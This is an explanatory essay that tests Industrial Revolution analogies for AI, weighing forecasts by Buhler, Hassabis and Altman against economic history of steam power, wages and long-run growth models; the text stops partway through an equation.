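# Industrial Revolution Analogies for AI and the Claim That Machine Thinking Will Far Exceed Human Thinking

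## What is being claimed

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from muscle, wind and water to engines and factories, and it began in Britain in about 1760. Since the 1940s mathematicians, and more recently investors and the heads of AI companies, have compared it to the effect of computers on cognitive work, which people do by thinking rather than by moving or shaping matter. People who make the comparison usually also forecast that machines will soon do most of the world's thinking, as engines already do most of its lifting and hauling. They seldom name a unit for measuring thinking, and depending on the unit, the forecast can be bold, long since true, or nearly meaningless.

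Konstantine Buhler, an investor, makes the strongest current version of the claim in Sequoia Capital's *The Cognitive Revolution*, an essay of September 2026. He writes that physical work went from "99% biological to 99.9% machine" over roughly two centuries. By his account, people did 99% of cognitive work a century ago, and machines will do 99.9% of it in the near future. Sequoia is a venture capital firm that profits when the young technology companies it invests in grow, so these figures come from an interested party. Buhler had already made the case in April 2026 to founders and AI researchers at the firm's yearly conference. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) reports that he described the change there as the same arc as the Industrial Revolution, "just bigger and faster".

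Buhler bases his argument on prices. Physical and cognitive work are both scarce, both have a price, and people use both to get things done. Engines made a unit of mechanical work far cheaper in 1900 than in 1800, and demand rose enormously, eventually including things nobody in 1800 could have bought, such as strawberries from another hemisphere in January. Buhler expects the same of thinking. He says most problems "go un-thought-about, because thinking is expensive". For example, a radiologist gives a scan minutes instead of hours, and a small business has no financial analyst. Cheap machine thinking would fill those gaps. Human thinking need not shrink for machines to reach 99.9% of all thinking, "because machines will compute much much more".

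If people do an amount H of thinking and machines do an amount M, the machine share is M/(M + H), and the ratio M/H is the share divided by one minus the share. A share of 99.9% therefore means that machines do 999 times as much thinking as all of humanity. At 99% they do 99 times as much, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes about ten times as much machine thinking.

It is unclear what M counts. Buhler defines physical work as force times distance, which can be measured in joules for both an ox and a diesel engine, but he defines cognitive work as thinking, which has no such unit. He counts computing in the sentence about 99.9%, then counts money in the next paragraph, where he splits a world economy of about $120 trillion roughly in half between the two kinds of work. He also lists payroll and route-finding as cognitive work that computers already do, at quadrillions of operations around the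 clock, but says that the mechanisation of the cognitive half has barely started. Both statements may be true, but probably only if he is measuring cognitive work in a different unit each time.

### The idea before language models

The comparison is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener observed that a fast computer could act as the central nervous system of an automatic factory, with photoelectric cells and thermometers for senses and motors for muscles. He wrote that the first industrial revolution was "the devaluation of the human arm by the competition of machinery", and that the modern one was bound to devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions".

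Wiener meant devaluation literally. An American labourer with a pick and shovel could not live on any wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive the new revolution, as skilled carpenters had survived the first, but the average person "of mediocre attainments or less" would have nothing to sell that anyone wanted to buy. He took this warning to American trade union officials, found a few of them sympathetic, and concluded that the unions were unprepared for such large questions. He compared the two revolutions again in a later book, in a chapter titled "The First and the Second Industrial Revolution". His worry was about the market value of human thinking, not about how much thinking machines would do in total or whether they would reach genius.

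Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, made a different claim, about how well machines would think and how soon. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, Turing (1951) thought it probable that machine thinking, once it had started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *Mocking AI Panic* quotes that line along with his remark, in his first BBC talk, that a machine that can think "might think more intelligently than we do".

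I. J. Good, a statistician and wartime codebreaker, proposed a mechanism by which machine thinking could far exceed human thinking. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the central passage, he defined it as a machine that greatly outdoes even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, that one could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage under the date 1965.

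Good's definition requires more than his argument needs, since a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would start the same loop. His argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the difficulty of finding each new improvement does not grow faster than the designer's ability. If it does, the sequence levels off. Good called the explosion unquestionable, which seems too strong. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, an anonymous website that collects such predictions, lists this forecast as closed and incorrect.

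### Hassabis and Altman

Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate and co-founder of Google DeepMind, told The Guardian in August 2025 that the change brought by AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse, 2025). He dropped the "maybe" in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, where he spoke of ten times the impact, ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century. He multiplied the two tens into "a hundred X" and added that this was probably an underestimate.

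The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that Hassabis attached the same numbers to artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the 20VC podcast. By AGI he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, and Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that he now expects one within two to three years. So, at least in this form, the comparison is about a machine that he thinks does not exist yet.

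Hassabis does not define "impact", and he tends to use the comparison as a premise. At Stanford he described economists who ask where AI shows up in gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, and his reply to them was "look, it's 10 times the Industrial Revolution", which is the claim they doubt. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. But he also told the Stanford audience that some of his peers are "way too certain", and suggested that some of the messaging may be motivated by a wish to raise money.

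Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made the best-known claim about the amount of thinking, and following it requires a few technical terms. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its rivals run on language models. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with text to predict what is likely to come next. It reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions, then usually refines it by rewarding good answers. In use, the parameters stay fixed, and the model writes its answer one token at a time.

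"Tokens processed" covers everything a model reads and writes, and "tokens generated" only what it writes. A model that reads a long contract to answer a one-line question processes many thousands of tokens and may generate a few dozen. Processing tokens takes arithmetic, and engineers measure computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second. As a rule of thumb, a conventional model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it writes, so one with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations per token.

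Altman made his comparison in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, published in December 2025 as *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025). MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation* transcribes the passage. Altman was answering a question about OpenAI's commitments to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing infrastructure, so he had to show that the world would want a great many tokens. He supposed that one AI company generates about 10 trillion tokens a day from its best models, and that each of 8 billion people produces about 20,000. He predicted that one company's models would come to produce "more tokens per day than all of humanity put together", then 10 times that, then 100 times that. *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) also quotes the forecast, with time stamps, and the two transcriptions differ only in minor details.

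Altman was describing the future. By his numbers, humanity produces 160 trillion tokens a day (8 billion people × 20,000 tokens each), and the company in his example produced a sixteenth of that. For machines to produce 100 times as many tokens as humanity, they would need to produce 16 quadrillion a day, or 1,600 times the company's output. The ratio of machine to human output would still be only about a tenth of what Buhler's 99.9% requires.

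He hedged heavily, calling his numbers "horribly rough" and "totally wrong", this way of talking "undisciplined", and the whole exercise in some sense "a really silly comparison". He also said that a fair count would include only the tokens that models produce, not those they consume. He defended the comparison only as a way to give a sense of the magnitude of the planet's "intellectual crunching" that happens in brains and in machines. Even that is shaky, because most human thinking never becomes words. Thompson mistakes the 20,000 tokens for words, which raises the human total from 160 trillion tokens to 213 trillion.

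### Three separate claims

Hassabis claims that AI will change the economy at least as much as industrialisation did. Altman claims that machines will do more thinking than people, while Turing and Good claimed that machines would think better than people. Buhler makes both the economic claim and the claim about quantity, but is more cautious about whether machines will think better. He thinks that wanting things, choosing between them, answering for the choice and earning other people's trust will stay human the longest, because they were never really cognition.

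People often run these together, as if establishing one settled the rest. It is fairly easy to see that it doesn't:

- Quantity without quality: a company could have its models write billions of mediocre product descriptions a day, and outproduce every human writer alive without a single good sentence.
- Quality without quantity: a machine might outdo every living physicist and cost so much to run that the world could afford three of them.
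- Quality without an economic transformation: AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies that professionals had not found in centuries of play. It changed Go.
- Quantity without an economic transformation: by Hassabis's account at Stanford, laboratories had worked out about 150,000 protein structures in fifty years when AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicted some 200 million. Around three million researchers use the results. Yet Hassabis told the same audience that the field has to stop talking about curing cancer in the hypothetical and actually cure it.
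- An economic transformation without quality: this is Wiener's forecast. Machines that handle only routine decisions could wreck the market for most people's labour without thinking better than a competent clerk.
- An economic transformation without quantity: machines might take over a few decisions that had been holding up everything else, while people went on doing most of the thinking.

Some arguments infer one claim from another, and Good's loop is the most famous. But each argument needs additional premises. Better machine designs lead to more thinking only once the chips and power stations are built, and more thinking greatly raises output only if a shortage of thinking was limiting the economy.

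### Four ways to count thinking

The claim about quantity still lacks a unit. There are at least four candidates, and Wiener's steam shovel offers a physical parallel for each.

- The **volume measure** counts words or tokens. For the shovel, this is the amount of earth moved, whether or not anyone wanted a hole.
- The **computation measure** counts FLOP/s and assigns each human brain an equivalent. For the shovel, this is the horsepower of the engine set against the power of human muscle.
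- The **labour measure** counts the human working time that the machine's work would replace. For the shovel, this is the number of labourers it would take to dig the same hole in the same time.
- The **value measure** counts what people pay. For the shovel, this is the bill for the digging.

Suppose a model drafts a letter a hundred times and its user sends one of the drafts. The volume measure counts a hundred letters. The computation measure counts the arithmetic behind all hundred, which would be far greater if a larger model had written the same words. The labour measure counts perhaps half an hour of a secretary's time, and the value measure counts a few cents. All four measurements are correct, but the machine's share of the world's letter-writing can be almost any size depending on which one is used.

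Each measure also has its own flaw. Measuring volume rewards waste. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming a huge issue* reports that Amazon employees admitted to running AI agents on unnecessary tasks to keep their places on an internal leaderboard. The computation measure depends on a figure for the brain that nobody can measure directly. The labour measure requires a guess about how long a person would have taken, which is difficult for the work Buhler is most excited about, the problems that nobody would have paid a person to think about.

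On the value measure, the falling price that drives Buhler's argument lowers the machines' share unless demand grows enough to offset it. Spending is price times quantity, so if the price of machine thinking falls tenfold, people have to buy more than ten times as much before spending on it rises. MBI Deep Dives makes this point against Altman's forecast using Illumina, which sells gene-sequencing equipment. Illumina's customers kept sequencing more, but the cost of sequencing fell faster, and the company's revenue was on course to be roughly flat from 2021 to 2026.

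## What the Industrial Revolution did to work, output and wages

Hassabis predicts that AI's impact will be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, and Buhler uses the history of engines to predict the future of thinking. Both comparisons depend on how large the Industrial Revolution was and how long it took. Economic historians have studied these questions for decades, and modern estimates of its size are much lower than older ones.

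### How fast Britain grew

The usual measure is output per head, which is GDP corrected for inflation and divided by population. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, uses a reconstruction of British GDP that he and four colleagues built from farm accounts, trade records, tax receipts and similar sources. They found that output per head grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, which would double it in about 145 years. Growth sped up from 0.19% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century to 0.44% between the 1750s and the 1800s, and to 0.74% between the 1800s and the 1850s. Compounded, the last two rates multiply output per head by about 1.8 between the 1750s and the 1850s, so "doubled in a century" slightly overstates the rise but is close enough for rough arithmetic.

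Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that output per worker grew by 0.38% a year between 1780 and 1830, and newer data broadly supports their estimate. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had put growth much higher, at 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Crafts (2020) finds in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that output per worker in 1820 was only 16% higher than in 1770, although Richard Arkwright had patented the water-powered spinning frame and James Watt the improved steam engine in 1769. The famous inventions changed a small part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of British workers, and new technology had barely changed farming or most services other than transport.

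Output per head grew no faster in the early nineteenth century than it had in some earlier periods. It rose by 0.76% a year in the half-century after the Black Death and by 0.82% a year in the second half of the seventeenth century. But the population fell in both of those periods, which left more land and equipment for each survivor. Between the 1800s and the 1850s, the population grew by 1.34% a year and output per head still rose, so total output grew by about 2.1% a year. Crafts estimates that the unusually fast population growth between 1770 and 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter in the older economy, but wages rose by about 12%. Most comparisons use growth per head, which therefore leaves out much of what was new.

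### Steam came late

Steam, the technology that people most associate with the period, did almost nothing for British productivity before 1830. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, dates its peak effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The working-paper version of the study, Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, includes these estimates of the horsepower of Britain's stationary steam engines, waterwheels and windmills:

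| Year | Steam | Water | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 |

Steam drew level with water only in 1830, and at that point engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital stock.

Crafts estimated steam's contribution to growth using growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. He counted the increase in steam power per worker, weighted by steam engines' share of national income, and then added the saving from cheaper power. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell by £3.90 in constant prices. Britain used about 9.66 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the saving came to £37.7 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. This added about 0.05 percentage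 points to annual growth over the forty years.

Steam, including railways, added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1800 and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850, peaked at 0.41 between 1850 and 1870, and fell to 0.31 between 1870 and 1910. Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and steam's major effect at about 80 years. For electricity in the United States, he cites a delay of about 40 years after the first commercial generating stations.

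Early steam engines were too expensive to run. Engines from before Watt burned about 30 pounds of coal to do work that took his engines 12.5. High-pressure engines did the same work with 5 pounds in the middle of the nineteenth century, and the best engines did it with 2 by the early twentieth. High pressure needed better boilers, and engineers had no proper theory of heat to guide them until about 1850. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, one steam horsepower cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

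These prices support part of Buhler's argument. The price of steam power fell about fivefold in a little over a century, while the quantity in use rose about 276-fold, so if the Lancashire prices are representative, total spending on it rose more than fiftyfold. In Illumina's case, demand for gene sequencing did not grow enough to make up for falling prices. Some of the increase in steam use came from growth in the whole economy rather than from lower prices.

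Machine work grew much more than output during the Industrial Revolution. Between 1760 and 1870, the power of Britain's engines, waterwheels and windmills grew 27-fold. Over about the same period, total output grew roughly sevenfold and output per head roughly doubled. This is partly because machines started from a small base, since people and animals did most of the work in 1760. For the same reason, a forecast that machine thinking will grow a thousandfold from a small base is by itself a poor guide to what will happen to GDP.

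Computers have already added more per year to growth in output per worker than steam ever did. In the United States, computing and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1990, and 1.79 points between 1996 and 2001. Crafts warns that the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality somewhat exaggerates the gap. His method also leaves out productivity gains that steam may have set off elsewhere, and it can't be used to estimate how fast Britain would have grown without steam engines. Those indirect gains were probably small before 1850, because inventors had originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. They may have been much larger later, as steamships cut the cost of trade and better engines made bigger factories practical.

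### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009) named a period of British history after him in *Engels' pause*. According to Allen, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. Buhler quotes all four numbers in Sequoia Capital's essay and concludes that the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines, were right about what the machines would do to their own lives but not about what they would do for their grandchildren.

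Allen's explanation is that capital was scarce. The new inventions made machines and buildings more valuable, which pushed the return on capital from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Property owners invested part of their income, but their savings took decades to pay for all the equipment the new methods could use. In the meantime, by his estimates, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about half, and the share going to profits more than doubled. Once there was enough capital, wages rose with productivity.

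Other historians blame the pause on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen sets these causes aside because his model reproduces the pause without them. That seems a bit hasty, since a model can fit the data while leaving out a real cause.

The figures are disputed. Allen took his 46% partly from Crafts and Harley's work, but Crafts says the same method gives 39%. The 12% comes from Charles Feinstein's wage index. Using Allen's own cost-of-living index raises it to 18%, and two rival wage series give 35% and 46.5%. Gregory Clark, who compiled the series with the highest figure, thinks workers were the winners of the Industrial Revolution, and if his series is right, there was no pause. Allen is not convinced by Clark's wage or GDP figures, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either rival series.

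Crafts also objects to the way Allen measured labour's share of income. Workers care about what their wages will buy, mostly food and rent, but their share of national income depends on how wages compare with the price of everything the country produces. The two measures of wages diverged because British factories were selling cotton cloth and other exports at rapidly falling prices. In Crafts's tables, output per worker rose by 38% between 1780 and 1840, while wages rose by 21% against the cost of living and by 44% against the price of British output.

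By this estimate, labour's share of national income rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell from 56% to 44%. Profits still rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but the increase came from landowners' rents, which fell from 22% to 8.5%. Crafts concludes that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly.

The 35% estimate comes from *Unreal wages?*, for which Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) collected records of about 6,800 payments to English workers hired by the year. Earlier studies multiplied a daily wage by 250, which assumes that people always worked 250 days a year. Humphries and Weisdorf instead added the value of board and lodging to the yearly payments, and found that incomes had been growing since about 1600, with a setback during the wars of the 1790s. They also compared yearly pay with daily pay and inferred that the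 working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution.

Part of the higher income was payment for extra days of work, and a labourer who earns more by giving up days off gains less than one whose daily wage has risen. The estimate also assumes that workers could move freely between yearly and daily hiring, so that both paid about the same over a year.

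Without Clark's series, the gap between living standards and output per worker remains, but it is smaller than Allen's headline numbers suggest. The averages are also a poor guide to what happened to workers who competed directly with the machines. Handloom weavers gained at first, because spinning machines gave them cheap yarn, and their numbers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then power looms spread. A weaver's weekly wage, which had risen from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, was back to 75 by 1830, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left.

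### Ten times bigger and ten times faster

Suppose that the Industrial Revolution doubled output per head in a century, and that AI does its work in a decade. "Ten times faster" is then clear enough, but "ten times bigger" has at least three meanings:

| Meaning of "ten times bigger" | Output per head after ten years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| The same doubling, at ten times the yearly rate | 2 times as high | 7% |
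| Ten times the multiple | 20 times as high | 35% |
| Ten doublings in place of one | 1,024 times as high | 100% |

With the measured 1.8-fold increase instead of a full doubling, the three growth rates become about 6%, 34% and 80%. These changes are small compared with the differences between the three rates.

China has sustained growth of around 7% a year for decades, though that rate would be astonishing in a rich country. No large economy has come near 35% a year for a decade. At 100% a year, a country's average income would rise from $50,000 to more than $50 million in ten years.

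Hassabis's own multiplication points to the most extreme of these readings. If "a hundred X" means growth a hundred times as fast, an economy that used to double once a century would double every year. He probably doesn't mean that. But the slogan fits a boom like China's about as well as a thousandfold increase in income, so it can't serve as a forecast of growth. Using steam as the base would give another answer, since ten times its largest contribution is only about four percentage points a year.

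### Do machines do 99.9% of physical work?

Buhler's claim that physical work was 99% biological before the engines came can't be right for Britain in 1760. Waterwheels, windmills and a few steam engines supplied 85,000 horsepower. If that was 1% of the total, people and animals must have supplied 8.4 million, or about one horsepower for each of Britain's roughly 8 million inhabitants. A labourer can sustain about a tenth of that. Even with a generous allowance of 3 million workers and a million horses, machines supplied about 6% of the total. The figure for the whole world may have been lower, since Britain had many mills.

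Nobody measures how much physical work people do, so the modern figure of 99.9% needs a rough calculation. If 3.5 billion workers each did 0.6 kilowatt-hours of physical work a day, 300 days a year, the total would be 630 billion kilowatt-hours, or 630 terawatt-hours (TWh). This is an upper bound, because a fit labourer might do 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work by turning a crank for eight hours, and most jobs require much less physical work than that.

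The world's total energy supply is roughly 170,000 TWh a year. Muscle work equals at most 0.4% of that. If the average worker does a quarter of the assumed amount, the share falls to 0.1%, which matches Buhler's figure of 99.9% for machines. Buhler makes the same comparison when he calls muscle "a rounding error in the global energy budget".

But most of the energy budget isn't physical work in his sense of force times distance. Much of it heats homes and furnaces, or escapes from engines and power stations as waste heat. Electric motors use somewhat less than half of the roughly 30,000 TWh of electricity that the world generates each year, and vehicles, ships and aircraft turn perhaps a quarter to a third of their fuel into motion. Together they probably do about 20,000 TWh of mechanical work a year. The upper bound for muscle is about 3% of that, which leaves machines with 97%. Machines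 would reach 99.9% only if the average worker did no more physical work each day than it takes to climb a hundred metres of stairs. The true share is probably around 99%, and lower if draught animals count. For the same amount of muscle work, a 99.9% share requires about ten times as much machine work as a 99% share.

Even a correct figure would be a poor measure of the value of the physical work people still do. Surgeons, hairdressers and electricians all work with their hands but use very little mechanical energy. People pay them for applying small forces in the right places. Machines can therefore do about 99% of physical work, measured in joules, while billions of people still earn a living with their hands. If the analogy holds, machines could do 99.9% of all thinking, measured in tokens or arithmetic, and people could still be paid well for the small remainder.

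### Horses and people

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its importance in production, just as horses had lost theirs in farming when tractors first reduced and then ended their role. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules at the peak, around the First World War, and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do the work, but it was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Wiener's labourer competing with a steam shovel is in the same position.

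People avoided the fate of horses during the Industrial Revolution, at least on average, because they could do mental work as well as physical work, while horses could offer only their muscles. An engine needs someone to design it, tend it, order its coal and keep its accounts, so mechanical power made mental work more useful even as it reduced the need for human strength. Leontief's comparison becomes worrying if machines can also think, because displaced workers would then have no obvious second skill to sell.

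Buhler answers with the example of farming. More than 75% of American workers farmed in 1800 and about 1% do now, and they moved into jobs that didn't exist in 1800, such as radiologist and software engineer. This doesn't answer Leontief, because many of the new jobs consisted of thinking, which AI companies now say they will automate. Britain followed the same pattern. Crafts cites estimates that lower-middle-class occupations grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, and Broadberry reports that services grew from 35% of British employment in 1871 to 80% in 2005.

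The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give a more careful version of the reply. As Crafts summarises their argument, automation displaces workers at first, but it also raises demand for labour by making the economy more productive. It also leads to new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage over machines. People can have this advantage even if machines are better at every task, as long as people are less far behind in some tasks than in others, because machines are then better employed elsewhere.

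Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something useful to do, but not that the work pays enough to live on. Horses had a comparative advantage in something too. If machines become cheap and plentiful enough, the wage for the remaining human tasks could fall below the cost of food and housing. The reply therefore depends on people still supplying something scarce, or on machines learning new tasks more slowly than the economy creates them. Past machines took on new tasks very slowly because each task needed a newly designed machine. AGI as Hassabis defines it could presumably learn a new office job about as quickly as a person could.

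Buhler's point about choice and responsibility is a better answer, because people are needed to make and answer for decisions such as signing a treaty, and horses never were. People also own property and vote, so they could live on income from the machines, or on taxes on that income, even if their labour was worth very little. But that would be a political solution, very different from moving into new kinds of work, as the farmer's grandson does when he becomes a radiologist.

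### How long the machines take to spread

How much of this happens within one working life depends on how fast the technology spreads. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow even when the first two are fast. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean that AI's effects will be minor.

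Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. A factory built for steam had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor, kept everything else, and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the floor around the flow of the product. This often required a new building and always required retraining workers and managers, which helps explain the forty-year delay.

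*Industrialization/Computerization Analogies*, an online forum post, argues that the assembly line is a better parallel for AI than the steam engine, for a similar reason: it reorganised work that steam had only powered. Its author guesses that AI will be able to fully replace workers in 15 to 30 years, because nobody will build such systems until they cost less than the people they replace. The post includes no calculation to support this guess.

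Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor, including the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reply that AI can spread much faster than electric motors did. A clerk or a doctor can start using a chatbot without a new building or their employer's permission. But faster adoption may not bring faster productivity gains. Factories that adopted electricity but kept their old shafts and belts did not see the gains until they rearranged the floor.

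A better objection is that rearranging the factory floor is itself cognitive work. An electric motor could not redesign the factory, train the staff or write the new procedures, but a sufficiently capable AI system might do all of that. AI could shorten the process a great deal if firms were slow because planning and training are hard, but much less if they were waiting for old equipment to wear out, for regulatory approval, or for managers to trust a new method.

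The historical delays are also less precise than they look, because they depend on the starting date. Crafts counts 80 years from Watt's steam engine, but counting from Thomas Newcomen's working engine of 1712 gives nearly 140. For AI, the starting date could be the first programs of the 1950s or the release of ChatGPT in 2022. A forty-year delay would have ended in the 1990s if counted from the first programs, but would last until the 2060s if counted from ChatGPT.

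Buhler accepts that speed is the main danger. He writes that a farmhand's son had forty years to become a factory hand during the Industrial Revolution, and that people may have five with AI. American farming shrank slowly, from 50% of employment in 1870 to 32% in 1910 and 11% in 1950, by Broadberry's figures, so much of the change could happen as old farmers retired and their children chose other work. Handloom weavers' wages took about 25 years to fall from their peak back to where they had started, and many of the weavers were still at the loom by then.

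## What very long records of growth show

The Industrial Revolution looks sudden in a record that spans millennia, although it looks slow from decade to decade. The world economy's early doublings probably took thousands of years, while the latest took only from 2000 to 2019. Economists who study such long periods usually count two great accelerations, the first from farming and the second from industry. Some argue that because growth has jumped twice, it could jump again, and they usually suggest AI as the cause.

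Even without ancient data, we can show that economic growth was once far slower than it is today. World output in 2019 was about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars. If it had always grown by 3% a year, it would have been only one dollar in about the year 940. The dispute is over how growth sped up and whether we can learn anything about the future from it.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divides the past into eras that each had their own steady growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits this pattern to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. Most come from the economist Brad DeLong, who derived them from population estimates. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson used two newer population figures, about 10,000 people at the start and about half a million around 750,000 BC.

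Within an era, output grows exponentially, so it always takes the same time to double. To join an old mode x to a new mode y, Hanson used the formula (x^p + y^p)^(1/p). A high p makes the new mode take over abruptly, and a p near zero makes the change very gradual. He estimated 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which helped farming and drew workers from it. His revision of May 2000 gives these estimates, with the speed-ups calculated here from the doubling times:

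| Era | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Doublings of output | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 145-fold |

The "previous era" for hunting is the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled roughly every 34 million years.

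Hanson then assumed that the next jump would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time by each of the three speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That would be a much larger speed-up than Hassabis's "10 times faster". An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

The start date of the next era is harder to estimate. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Using the 16 doublings of the brain era gives 2072. Hanson also tried counting only the doublings of the dominant mode, which gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson (2000), he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

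This evidence is weak because economic history contains only two jumps, and Hanson concedes that the growth of brains is not directly comparable with the growth of output. His two-week figure for the next doubling time also depends heavily on his formula. A sum of four exponentials fit almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it allowed a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. An announcement of his earlier work, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years.

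Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, very close to the 37-fold rise in his data. His preferred model predicted 22-fold, mainly because it dated the full arrival of industry to 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his timing estimates were less reliable than his growth rate estimates.

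The years since then also test his model. When two modes are equally large, his formula makes the economy grow at the average of their rates, so output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years around 2020. The latest doubling took 19 years. The measures differ, because DeLong (1998) "somewhat arbitrarily" added a fourfold increase in output per head since 1800 to account for new kinds of goods. Spreading that adjustment evenly over two centuries would cut the 19 years to about 16, which is still longer than the model's 12.5.

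In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson still expects the economy to start doubling every month or faster within a century or so, though he admits that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

His account of how a new mode begins may be more useful than his dates. Many things grow faster than the economy, and nearly all slow down once the economy is too small to support them. Very rarely, one of them changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match. Scientific journals, for example, were doubling every 15 years from about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Machine thinking could be at a similar stage now, but chips and tokens would also grow rapidly in an ordinary boom.

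### One accelerating curve

The rival reading is that growth speeds up continuously because a bigger economy grows faster, and that the agricultural and industrial revolutions are bumps on one long curve rather than the starts of separate eras. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. On their curve, population reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The date was apparently a joke, but the mathematics was sound. The economist Michael Kremer later extended the population series back a million years and based the curve on a theory of economic growth.

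David Roodman applied the idea to output for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving that funds work on AI safety. He published a plain-language essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), and a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The basic equation is:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is world output, t is time, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and Y grows exponentially. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises with Y, so Y grows faster than exponentially.

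Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^b, so the next doubling takes 1/2^b as long. With b = 0.55, that is about 68% as long. After a doubling that took 19 years, the next would take 13 years, then 9, then 6, and so on. Infinitely many of these later doublings would fit into about 41 years. Starting from 2019, output would be infinite by about 2060.

Calculus gives the same result. Starting from output Y0, the solution is:

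Y = (Y0^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

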